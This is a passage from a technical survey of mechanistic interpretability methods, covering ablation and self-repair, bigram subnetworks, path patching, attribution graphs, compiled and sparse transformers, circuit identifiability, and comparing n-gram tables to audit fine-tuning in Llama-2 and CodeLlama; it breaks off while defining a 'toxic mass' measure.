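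A whole MLP may also be too large a unit for a removal experiment. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of heads and MLPs into perpendicular directions using *singular value decomposition*, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices. They trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions on a task. In a well-studied circuit for completing sentences with the right name, only a few directions within each head contributed meaningfully. Removing the whole head would also remove whatever its other directions do. Similarly, MLP 18 in Llama-2-7B favours both "-ing" and "-ity", and removing all of it can't show whether these suffixes come from one mechanism or two.

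### Components that compensate for each other

Overdetermination is a reasonable suggestion, because other researchers have observed it directly. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified *name mover* heads, which copy *Mary* to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads that had contributed little began to do the same job. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar response when they removed whole attention layers, and named their paper, *The Hydra Effect*, after it.

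Researchers call this *self-repair*. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it in several families of models when they removed single heads. The repair varied a lot between prompts. It was usually incomplete but sometimes more than made up for the loss. They traced part of it to the final normalisation, which involves no backup component.

Normalisation can hide the effect of removing a head, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the final residual stream is (7, 1), with a root mean square of 5, and the first number after normalisation is the logit for *Mary*, 7/5 = 1.4. A head that contributes (2, 0) seems to be responsible for 2/5 = 0.4 of that logit. Removing the head leaves (5, 1), which has a root mean square of only 3.61, so the logit falls by just 0.01, to 1.39. In a real model, one head makes up a much smaller part of the vector,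 so the rescaling usually hides less.

If a large drop supports a label and a small one is attributed to self-repair, no result can count against the label. Chen and colleagues could test their explanation by removing head 30 together with other heads whose tables favour the same phrases. If overdetermination is responsible, removing the group should lower the logit by far more than the sum of the separate drops. They could also measure head 30's direct contribution by multiplying its output by the unembedding before any later block has responded to it.

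### Bigram subnetworks

Chang and Bergen started from the bigram probabilities of English web text and searched for the weights that reproduce them, rather than choosing a path and reading its table. They used models of up to about a billion parameters from GPT-2 and Pythia, an open model family with saved checkpoints.

The search leaves the model's weights as they are and trains a mask $M$ with one number for each weight. The number passes through a sigmoid, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and this value multiplies the weight. The mask minimises

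$$\text{Loss}(M, x) = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(P(x),\, \text{Model}_M(x)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\|M\|_1}{|M|}$$

Here $P$ is the bigram distribution, $|M|$ is the number of entries in the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping weights. During training, the sigmoid becomes steeper and pushes the values towards 0 or 1. For example, it maps a mask number of 0.5 to 0.62 at first, and to 0.993 once it is ten times as steep. At the end, each weight is either kept or set to zero. The embedding, unembedding and normalisation weights are always kept.

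Chang and Bergen measured the match by correlating the subnetwork's *surprisals* with those of the bigram model. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual next token. In every model they tried, the best subnetwork had a correlation above 0.95. Subnetworks stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the full model, and much smaller ones did nearly as well. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of about 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reached a correlation of 0.959.

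The first MLP holds the largest share of these weights. By the end of Pythia 1B's training, 82.1% of the subnetwork is in MLPs and 17.9% in attention blocks. The best time to find the subnetwork is early in training. At step 4,000, half a million weights can reach a correlation of about 0.949, but at the last checkpoint, step 143,000, the same number of weights reaches only 0.919. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reuses the same weights for more refined predictions.

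### Did the search find the bigrams or create them?

A search over hundreds of millions of weights might produce bigram predictions from almost anything. Chang and Bergen tested this by running it on models with random weights, and on models with random blocks but trained embeddings and unembeddings. They also measured what the embeddings can do without any blocks. The table gives the correlation with bigram surprisals. The searches had no penalty for keeping weights, and the GPT-2 model is a retrained copy:

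| Model or part | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of a random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork of random blocks with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings, no blocks | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings and a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

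With trained embeddings, the search for a bigram subnetwork did almost as well in random blocks as in trained ones, so finding such a subnetwork is poor evidence that training put a bigram mechanism in the blocks. Much of the necessary information is in the embeddings, and a search or a fitted map can extract it. Chang and Bergen accept this and don't claim that the full model makes bigram predictions at some intermediate layer.

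The row without blocks helps judge jet bigrams because it measures the direct path, which Chen and colleagues turn into a table. In Pythia 1B, the direct path's surprisals match those of bigrams about as well as the full model's do, but in Pythia 160M the match is much worse. Chang and Bergen conclude that the embeddings alone don't reproduce the bigram table that Elhage and colleagues derived for a model without blocks. This agrees with the earlier argument that other components do some of the bigram prediction. Nobody has reported the same correlation for OLMo-7B.

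### Removing the subnetwork

Since the search can succeed even in random blocks, the removal experiment matters more. Chang and Bergen removed the small subnetworks, not those with 10 million weights, and measured each model's loss on 1.2 million tokens of held-out text. Removing an equal number of random weights, distributed over the same matrices, had almost no effect. Removing the bigram subnetwork severely damaged the model, and its text degenerated into repetitions of one frequent token.

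They also trained "optimal" subnetworks to imitate the full model with as few weights as possible. Removing one of these did about as much damage as removing a bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less, although the optimal subnetworks were slightly larger. In Pythia 1B, 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork's weights were also in the optimal subnetwork, 15.3 times the roughly 2.5% expected by chance.

This is better evidence than the jet removals because the control removes the right number of random weights from the right places. A stricter control would also match the weights by size, since a search for a few useful weights will probably favour large ones, and setting a large weight to zero changes more than setting a small one to zero. This would show how much of the damage comes from the size of the weights alone.

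Removing the bigram subnetwork also damages more than bigram prediction. Chang and Bergen write that removing a circuit should ideally subtract its behaviour and leave the rest. A model that had lost only its bigram statistics should still be able to copy a name from earlier in the text. But the model could no longer write coherently. Its later blocks may depend on the first MLP to convert the current token into something they can use. In GPT-2 large, the first layer rotates the vectors sharply away from the current token and towards the next one, and the bigram subnetwork reproduces this rotation. So the experiment shows that the model needs these weights, but not that it needs them specifically for bigrams.

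### Path patching

Deleting a component blocks every route through it and may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) introduced a more precise method, *path patching*, in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*. It replaces what one component passes to another with the value from a run on a slightly different prompt, and leaves the component's other routes alone. They used it to refine an existing explanation of induction heads.

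Take the clean prompt "The Transformer is popular. The Trans" and the altered prompt "The Reformer is popular. The Trans", and suppose that the tokeniser splits *Reformer* into *Re* and *former*. In the clean prompt, an induction head should attend to the early *former* because *Trans* came before it. To test whether that information arrives from a previous-token head, a researcher would do the following:

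1. Run both prompts and record what the previous-token head writes at the early *former*. In the clean run, it writes that the preceding token was *Trans*; in the altered run, that it was *Re*.
2. Run the clean prompt again. When the induction head computes its key at *former*, substitute the previous-token head's output from the altered run. All other components that read this output still receive the clean version.
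3. Let the model finish, and read the logit of the final *former*.

Suppose this logit is 6 on the clean prompt, 2 on the altered prompt and 3 in the patched run. Changing one connection then lowers the logit by 3, out of a total difference of 4 between the prompts. The rest must come through other routes or from interactions between them. If the researcher patched the induction head's query instead and the logit stayed at 6, that connection would carry none of the difference.

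Path patching detects only information that differs between the original and altered prompts, so the choice of altered prompt matters. Suppose the altered prompt is "The Translation is popular. The Trans", with "Translation" split into *Trans* and *lation*. The previous-token head then writes nearly the same thing in both runs, because the word's first token is *Trans* in both. Patching the same connection would change almost nothing, even though the model depends on it just as much.

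Path patching also leaves the interpretation to the researcher. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained on different languages, calls it the field's most widely accepted technique but notes that, on its own, it identifies only which heads are important. An n-gram table could supply a guess about what such a head does. Chen and colleagues call their own experiments mainly observational and suggest that jet expansions could help guide interventions such as path patching. A direct test of an MLP's bigram table would patch only the connection from that MLP to the unembedding, so no later block could respond.

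Testing every connection takes a lot of compute. OLMo-7B has 1,024 heads, which form more than 500,000 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and testing each pair takes a separate run for every pair of prompts. Even patching whole components one at a time can take too much compute in a large model, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*. They studied a faster method that estimates all the effects from gradients and found that it can miss important components.

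A gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of changing an attention score. If a head attends to two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, the first receives 99.995% of the attention. Lowering its score to 0 would reduce this to 50%, but the softmax is almost flat at 10, so the gradient-based estimate is a fall of only 0.05 percentage points. An auditor who relied on this estimate would wrongly dismiss whatever component had raised the score.

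### Attribution graphs

To find readable parts of a model and trace the connections between them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a *cross-layer transcoder* in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). This network imitates the model's MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, whose top prediction matched the original model's in only about half of cases.

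For a particular prompt, they make the match exact by holding the attention weights and normalisation factors constant, as Golden did, and adding vectors that correct the transcoder's errors. Every feature then acts linearly on later ones. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 2, and each unit adds 1.5 to the input of a feature that promotes *Austin*, the connection has a strength of 3. An *attribution graph* maps these connections from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the predicted token, with the weak connections left out.

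The correction vectors appear in the graph as error nodes. They serve the same role as the remainder in a jet expansion, so the exact match isn't evidence of a good explanation. Like Golden's matrices, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended to a token. Anthropic's July 2025 follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, began to address this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

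The causal evidence comes from changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a route from *Dallas* through features for Texas to *Austin*. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered *Sacramento*. This result is much more specific than a drop in one logit, because the graph predicted the new answer.

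Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them what they considered satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successful cases as examples and warn that even these graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. The method can therefore give auditors strong evidence about some individual outputs, but a failed graph gives them little evidence about whether a dangerous mechanism is present.

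### What to put in place of a removed part

Researchers can remove a component by setting its output to zero, replacing it with its average over many texts, or replacing it with its output from another prompt. Suppose a component contributes 6 to a logit on the current prompt, 5 on average and 4 on the other prompt. If the other contributions stay the same, these methods lower the logit by 6, 1 and 2 respectively.

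Setting a component's output to zero also removes the part of that output that is the same for every input. This could account for some of the large drops in Chen and colleagues' table, if they removed MLPs in this way. For example, if an MLP adds about 9 to the logit of "-ly" whatever the current token, removing it would lower that logit by about 9, even though the MLP does nothing bigram-like. Replacing the MLP's output with its average would keep that constant, so any drop would reflect only the part that changes with the input.

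The choice also affects tests of whole circuits, in which researchers keep the circuit and ablate everything else. In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores for published circuits changed considerably with apparently minor decisions, such as which replacement value to use and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. In the name example, an altered prompt with different names tests whether the circuit identifies *Mary*. If the altered prompt keeps both names and only changes who gives the drink, the circuit no longer has to determine which names are in the sentence.

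Averaging the scores can also hide errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full model's logit for the correct name exceeds its logit for the incorrect name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit appears to recover 100% of the behaviour, although its margin is off by a full logit on each prompt. An auditor would need the error on each prompt and results from more than one kind of ablation.

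### Comparing a circuit with random ones

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour disappears without it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Some of the tests compare the proposed circuit with randomly drawn ones, because even a carefully measured score is weak evidence for a circuit if most random circuits would match it.

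Researchers applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. The circuits built by hand into small models met the tests' criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. This suggests that the tests can recognise a real circuit, and that the discovered circuits are at best approximate descriptions of what the models do. The results don't show that a circuit that passes is the only one that would. That problem is easier to study in models whose structure is known.

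The same approach would work for the labelled heads in OLMo-7B. The first attention block has 32 heads, so a researcher could remove each one and measure the logit of *s* after "Lemma let". If the label is meaningless, head 2 has a 1 in 32 chance of producing the largest drop. Testing all four phrases this way would take 128 removals. If the labels are meaningless, the probability that each labelled head produces the largest drop for its own phrase is about one in a million, so that result would be strong evidence against chance even though the drops are tiny.

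## Evidence from models whose structure is known or made simple

Controls can show that a label fits a component better than chance, but researchers cannot check whether a structure extracted from an ordinary language model is correct, because training produces weights without a record of the algorithm they carry out. Researchers have therefore tried extraction on transformers whose algorithm they know, or which they trained to make the algorithm easier to read.

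### Transformers compiled from a program

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. *Select* chooses which positions to read from and *aggregate* combines what is there, as an attention head does. Element-wise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. Lindner and colleagues (2023) then built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights (described in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, 2024). *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) notes that models compiled this way can help evaluate interpretability methods.

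For example, one researcher could write a program that copies each token to the following position and compile it into transformer weights. A second researcher who hasn't seen the program would then run an extraction method on those weights. The method should report that one head copies the previous token, whatever that token is. A list of the head's highest-scoring trigrams might be accurate but would miss this rule. Repeating the test with many programs would show how often the method is right and how often it reports a structure that isn't there, which no experiment on OLMo-7B can show.

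Compiled models are easy cases, though, because a compiler need not produce *superposition*, the overlap between feature directions often found in the residual stream of trained transformers. A method that works on compiled models may therefore fail on trained ones, although it is probably not worth trying elsewhere if it fails on compiled models.

The other limit is that somebody has to know the algorithm. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write weights directly and did not let it train them. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, every run on 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, reached 100% accuracy on new examples. The smallest models with perfect accuracy during the search had a median of 166 parameters.

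The model for greatest common divisors replaces a pair of numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two. It turns 12 and 8 into (4, 8), then (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), and the answer is 4. The network repeats this step 1,000 times, which is exactly enough for 999 and 1, but 2,000 and 1 would need about twice as many steps. Anyone who knows the algorithm can work out this limit, even though tests on three-digit numbers can't reveal it.

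Language has no such algorithm to copy. On four language tasks, the agent's models scored well above a simple baseline on three and failed on the fourth, paraphrase recognition. Its best sentiment classifier relies on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for words like *not*.

### Training a model to become a program

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lets training find the algorithm but restricts the architecture to make the result readable. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each block appends its output to the list instead of adding it to a shared vector, so features can't overlap. Each attention head can only copy a number from one position, and each small MLP usually takes just two numbers as input. The choices of positions and inputs are soft at the start of training, and a temperature setting gradually makes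 them all-or-nothing.

The extraction then has three steps:

1. For each attention head, test whether it always reads from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest value in a window.
2. For each small MLP, record its inputs and outputs and search for a formula that fits them.
3. Start at the output and substitute these descriptions backwards until only the input tokens are left.

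One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If $x_t$ is the current bit and $x_{t-1}$ the previous one, the extracted code computes

$$v = 3.57\,(x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41) - 0.61$$

$$y_t = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x_t + 0.17\,x_{t-1}$$

Multiplying this out gives about $0.99x_t + 0.99x_{t-1} - 2.00x_tx_{t-1}$, plus a constant close to zero. Rounding the coefficients gives $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_tx_{t-1}$, which gives the correct output for all four pairs of bits.

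Zhang and colleagues tried 29 tasks with models of one or two layers and sequences of ten items. Of the 24 tasks on which they could measure accuracy, the extracted programs scored 100% on 20, 98% and 99% on two others, 67% on division by three, and 2% on a physics task about magnetism. The other five tasks involve continuous quantities, and the programs' typical errors on them were below 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search can't express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate would probably be lower on an unselected set of tasks. The restrictions also reduce what the model can learn. A small model failed to learn the three-bit version of the task above when each of its MLPs took two inputs, but succeeded when each could take three. Zhang and colleagues expect that combining information from many positions may require more layers as the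 sequence gets longer.

### Decompiling ordinary small transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers in the usual way, each on one task, and translated the weights into a dialect of RASP. The translation follows the path expansion closely, with one variable for each path through the attention heads. Unlike a jet expansion, it keeps the softmax and the MLPs whole. The program adds the scores from different paths inside the softmax, which preserves the competition for attention that skip-trigram tables leave out.

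Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. For a model with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the resulting program has 16,201,616 lines, far too many to read. They therefore prune every part whose removal barely changes the output and replace learned matrices with simple named operations where they can. Pruning leaves three lines, which count the characters and favour the one with the highest count. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task starts at 56 lines and reduces to one equivalent to these three.

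Some of the programs are familiar from earlier work on n-grams and circuits. One model learned strings made of a run of *a*s, then *b*s, and so on up to *e*. Its program is a single matrix that lists which symbols can follow the current one, so a bigram table is the whole algorithm. Another model copies a sequence of unique tokens, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. The procedure automatically found its program, which is an induction head.

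Decompilation counts as successful if the resulting program matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. A match requires the same prediction at every position that the training loss covers, which is much stricter than a high cosine similarity. The models had one to four layers and were trained on sequences of up to about 50 tokens. The comparison used sequences of up to 150 tokens. Decompilation succeeded on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

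In all eight algorithmic successes, the model also worked on sequences longer than those in training, while no model did so on the three tasks that failed. Huang and colleagues conclude that models which generalise to longer inputs often contain simple programs, and that the others probably rely on something messier.

The formal-language results complicate this conclusion, because five of the models that failed to decompile had perfect accuracy at every length. One of them checks whether brackets match when they are nested at most three deep. The method succeeded when the limit was two, four or twelve, so the task itself doesn't make a simple program unlikely. The method failed on this model because it couldn't replace the layer normalisation with a linear operation. An auditor therefore shouldn't take a failed extraction as evidence that a model has no simple mechanism.

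Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the model's training data are so varied. They think the model might contain readable sub-programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they haven't tested this.

### Language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code instead of on one artificial task at a time. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

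They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a target when they replaced each part outside the circuit with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a *dense* model (one without the restriction on weights) that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

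The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them, so even in a circuit this small the components also do other work.

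Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. If the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40, which is lower than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did.

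One of Huang and colleagues' bracket programs also uses averages but avoids this problem. It compares the surplus of opening brackets with the frequency of the start-of-text marker, and as the text gets longer, both values shrink at the same rate. A test on short lists might not distinguish the two algorithms, but reading the circuits shows which one will fail.

Sparsity makes models much less capable. At a fixed total size, a sparser model makes worse predictions. A larger model can make up for this, but Gao and colleagues haven't kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

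### Can people read single weights?

Gao and colleagues started from chosen tasks, so their circuits don't show how much of the rest of the model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled non-zero weights from the MLPs and asked when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model, which proposed up to 100 short rules as Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

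They score a rule by switching the weight back on only where the rule applies. If $\Delta$ is the rise in the model's loss when the weight is off everywhere, and $\Delta_f$ is the rise when it is on only where rule $f$ applies, then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta}$$

The *inverse* is recovery measured with the weight turned on only where the rule does *not* apply. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse. For example, if $\Delta$ is 0.0008, $\Delta_f$ is 0.0001 and the rise for the opposite rule is 0.0007, then recovery is 0.875, the inverse is 0.125 and the score is 0.875. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

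Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each chosen rule on text that had played no part in writing or choosing it. The strictest measure uses ten separate samples and requires a high average score that is clearly above what they would expect from an uninterpretable weight. The table gives the percentage of sampled weights that pass. The two middle rows are models that Drori (2026) trained on simple stories, with the same architecture but different sparsity, and the last is a small ordinary language model:

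| Model | Text used to choose the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse models clearly do better, but most of their non-zero weights remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but this counts the zeros as explained. In a model with 99% zeros, explaining 15% of the other weights brings the total to 99.15%, even though 85% of the non-zero weights have no explanation. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the ranking of the four models stays the same.

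A single label can leave out much of what a neuron does. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds strongly to verbs such as *said* and *whispered*, so a researcher who looked only at its activations would call it a speech-verb detector. The neuron has 86 inputs with non-zero weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise the neuron's activity on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs of thought such as *believed*, and one lowers it on *would* and *could*. Seven respond to punctuation, and the other three respond to narrower patterns, one of them the word *as*.

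Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim list this "as" detector, with a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22, among the neuron's strongest results. Taken literally, these numbers mean that the weight helps after *as* and does slight harm elsewhere, so the model would do better if the weight were active only after *as*. But they warn that recovery can also exceed 1 when a weight's total effect is so small that noise dominates the ratio. The label for *would* and *could* is even weaker, with a recovery of 0.27 and an inverse of 0.73, so most of that weight's effect occurs where the rule doesn't apply.

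The form of the rules also limits what this method can find. One weight in the circuit for closing strings keeps the model from closing a string too early. The best rule that uses only the current token scores −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that can look back up to eight tokens scores 0.83. A bigram table also uses only the current token, so someone who relied on one could wrongly conclude that this weight has no readable role.

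### When several circuits fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues (2025) reported that many different circuits can explain the same small network equally well, even when every weight is visible. Statisticians call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the evidence, and a circuit may not meet that standard.

A network with four neurons is enough to show the problem. It receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and should output 1 if they differ. Its neurons are $a = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $b = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, $c = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $d = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and it outputs 1 if $a + b + c - 2d$ is greater than 0.5:

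| Inputs | a + b | c − 2d | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every output is still correct if a researcher keeps only $a$ and $b$, or only $c$ and $d$, and sets the other neurons to zero. The first circuit compares the bits, while the second counts the ones and cancels the count when there are two. Of the 16 possible sets of neurons, six give the right output for every input. Neither preferring the smallest circuit nor requiring a perfect faithfulness score determines which one to choose. Jet expansions have a similar problem, since different centres and weights give different paths.

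One reply is that people don't always need a unique explanation, since either circuit predicts the network's output perfectly. This helps less when someone wants to change the network, because deleting $a$ and $b$ would have no effect on its answers. They need a description that includes both circuits.

A second reply is that circuits may differ in ways that don't matter to the algorithm. Huang and colleagues trained ten models to find the most frequent character, changing only the random seed. After pruning, the models had seven different graphs of connections, but all ten gave the same program. This suggests that programs can be more stable than circuits, though it doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues directly, because the graphs come from different models rather than from several explanations of one model. On another task, copying strings in which every pair of neighbouring tokens is unique,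 the programs also differed, and seven decompiled models gave seven graphs and four programs.

Restricting the architecture can also narrow down which formula a model could be using. In a task about a spring, Zhang and colleagues' model usually learned $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. When they hid the two previous outputs, it learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$ instead. Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so tests of outputs alone can't distinguish them. The researchers know the restricted model uses the second because it couldn't read the previous outputs that the first requires. An ordinary transformer can usually read all the values in both formulas.

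### From readable models to ordinary ones

Drori's two models provide the most direct evidence on whether the readability of sparse models carries over to dense ones, since they share an architecture and a training text. The share of weights that are robustly interpretable is 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Single weights may be the wrong unit in a dense model, and paths or learned features may do better, but this result gives no reason to expect readability to carry over.

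Labels that seem right on the text used to choose them can fail on new text, as the results for Pythia-70m show. On the text used to choose the rules, 12% of the model's weights seemed interpretable, but on ten new samples only 0.4% did. Chen and colleagues' labels for OLMo-7B had no comparable check. They would not necessarily fail at the same rate, because they describe whole MLPs, which have far larger effects than single weights.

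The algorithms found in sparse models seem to carry over to dense models better than their readability does. The long lists that caused errors in Gao and colleagues' sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, from which nobody had extracted a circuit. Researchers can therefore use a readable model to identify a specific failure, then test an ordinary model for it without interpreting that model. Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate between their internal states. These results are preliminary, and anyone using the sparse model as a stand-in would have to show that it computes its answers in the same way as the dense one.

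Researchers could test jet expansions the same way as the other methods. Huang and colleagues' model for runs of letters is a natural first case, since its n-gram tables should show which letters can follow which. A harder test would be whether the method detects cancellation in a compiled model where one path stores a bigram table and another cancels some of its entries.

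## Evidence from comparing models: can extracted structures support an audit?

Auditors check whether a model has properties that its developers or users should know about. They seldom know the model's algorithm in advance, but they can often get versions of the model from before and after a round of fine-tuning. Even if they can't fully explain either version, they may be able to explain what the fine-tuning changed.

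Chen and colleagues propose comparing two versions of a model through their n-gram tables instead of their weights. Subtracting one model's weights from another's works only if both have the same architecture, and it gives billions of small numbers that nobody can read. Bigram tables can be subtracted as long as the models share a vocabulary, and each entry in the difference concerns one pair of tokens. The auditor still needs the weights of both versions, which the developers of closed models rarely release.

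### Subtracting two tables

Suppose an auditor extracts the same path from a model before and after fine-tuning and finds these probabilities for the second token given the first:

| Pair | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| at least | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| `** kwargs` | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |

In Python, `**kwargs` lets a function accept any number of named arguments, so the rise suggests that the new training text contained Python code. Sorting the pairs by their change puts this one first. If the auditor instead sorts each model's pairs by probability and compares the two lists, "more than" comes first in both, and the Python pair only moves from third place to second.

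Chen and colleagues compare sorted lists side by side, and have built a web interface for doing so.

### Llama-2 and CodeLlama

Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama-2 further on a very large amount of code, and made a second version with additional Python. Chen and colleagues extracted the top 1,000 bigrams from the seven-billion-parameter version of all three models and print roughly every 50th pair. Five of the rows are below, with a dot where one token ends and the next begins:

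| Place in the list | Llama-2 | CodeLlama | CodeLlama with more Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | more · than | like · wise | like · wise |
| 150 | all · erg | get · ters | no · isy |
| 400 | trust · ees | Protest · s | can · nab |
| 700 | ag · ged | add · itionally | `**` · kwargs |
| 850 | Tom · orrow | process · ors | Assert · ions |

They cite `**kwargs`, "getters" and "Assertions" as signs that fine-tuning taught the models about programming, and suggest that developers could use such tables to check whether fine-tuning has worked.

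The printed rows are weak evidence for this. The conference paper prints 18 of the 1,000 pairs for each model, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 relate to code. They name two code-related pairs in the Python model's column, `**kwargs` and "Assertions", and none in Llama-2's. Two code-related pairs placed at random among the 36 entries in these columns would both land in the Python column about 24% of the time. A reader could also count "ascii" and "tagging" for the Python model, but might then have to count "bookmark" for Llama-2. The first version of the paper prints one more row, which adds "Programme" for CodeLlama and "blogger" for the Python model, but this doesn't settle the question.

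The table also doesn't show where `**kwargs` ranks in Llama-2. Llama-2's training text included some code, so the pair could rank 690th there without changing the printed rows. In both code models, the top entry changes from "more than" to "likewise", which has no obvious connection to programming.

These problems would be easy to fix because the full lists exist. A researcher could remove the model names, shuffle the 3,000 pairs and ask several people to mark the ones related to code. They could also measure the change directly by comparing the probability of *kwargs* after `**` in all three models.

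Even a clear result would concern an easy case, because researchers already knew what CodeLlama had learned before they extracted a table, and its fine-tuning was far longer than most. Auditors more often want to identify a change they haven't been told about, or to check whether training removed something.

### Toxic mass before and after chat training

Chen and colleagues studied removal using Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta trained from Llama-2-7B to hold conversations and avoid harmful answers. Meta mainly used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

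To measure what this did to toxic associations, they define a model's *toxic mass* as

$$M = \sum_{(z_1, z_2) \in Q} P(z_2 \mid z_1)$$

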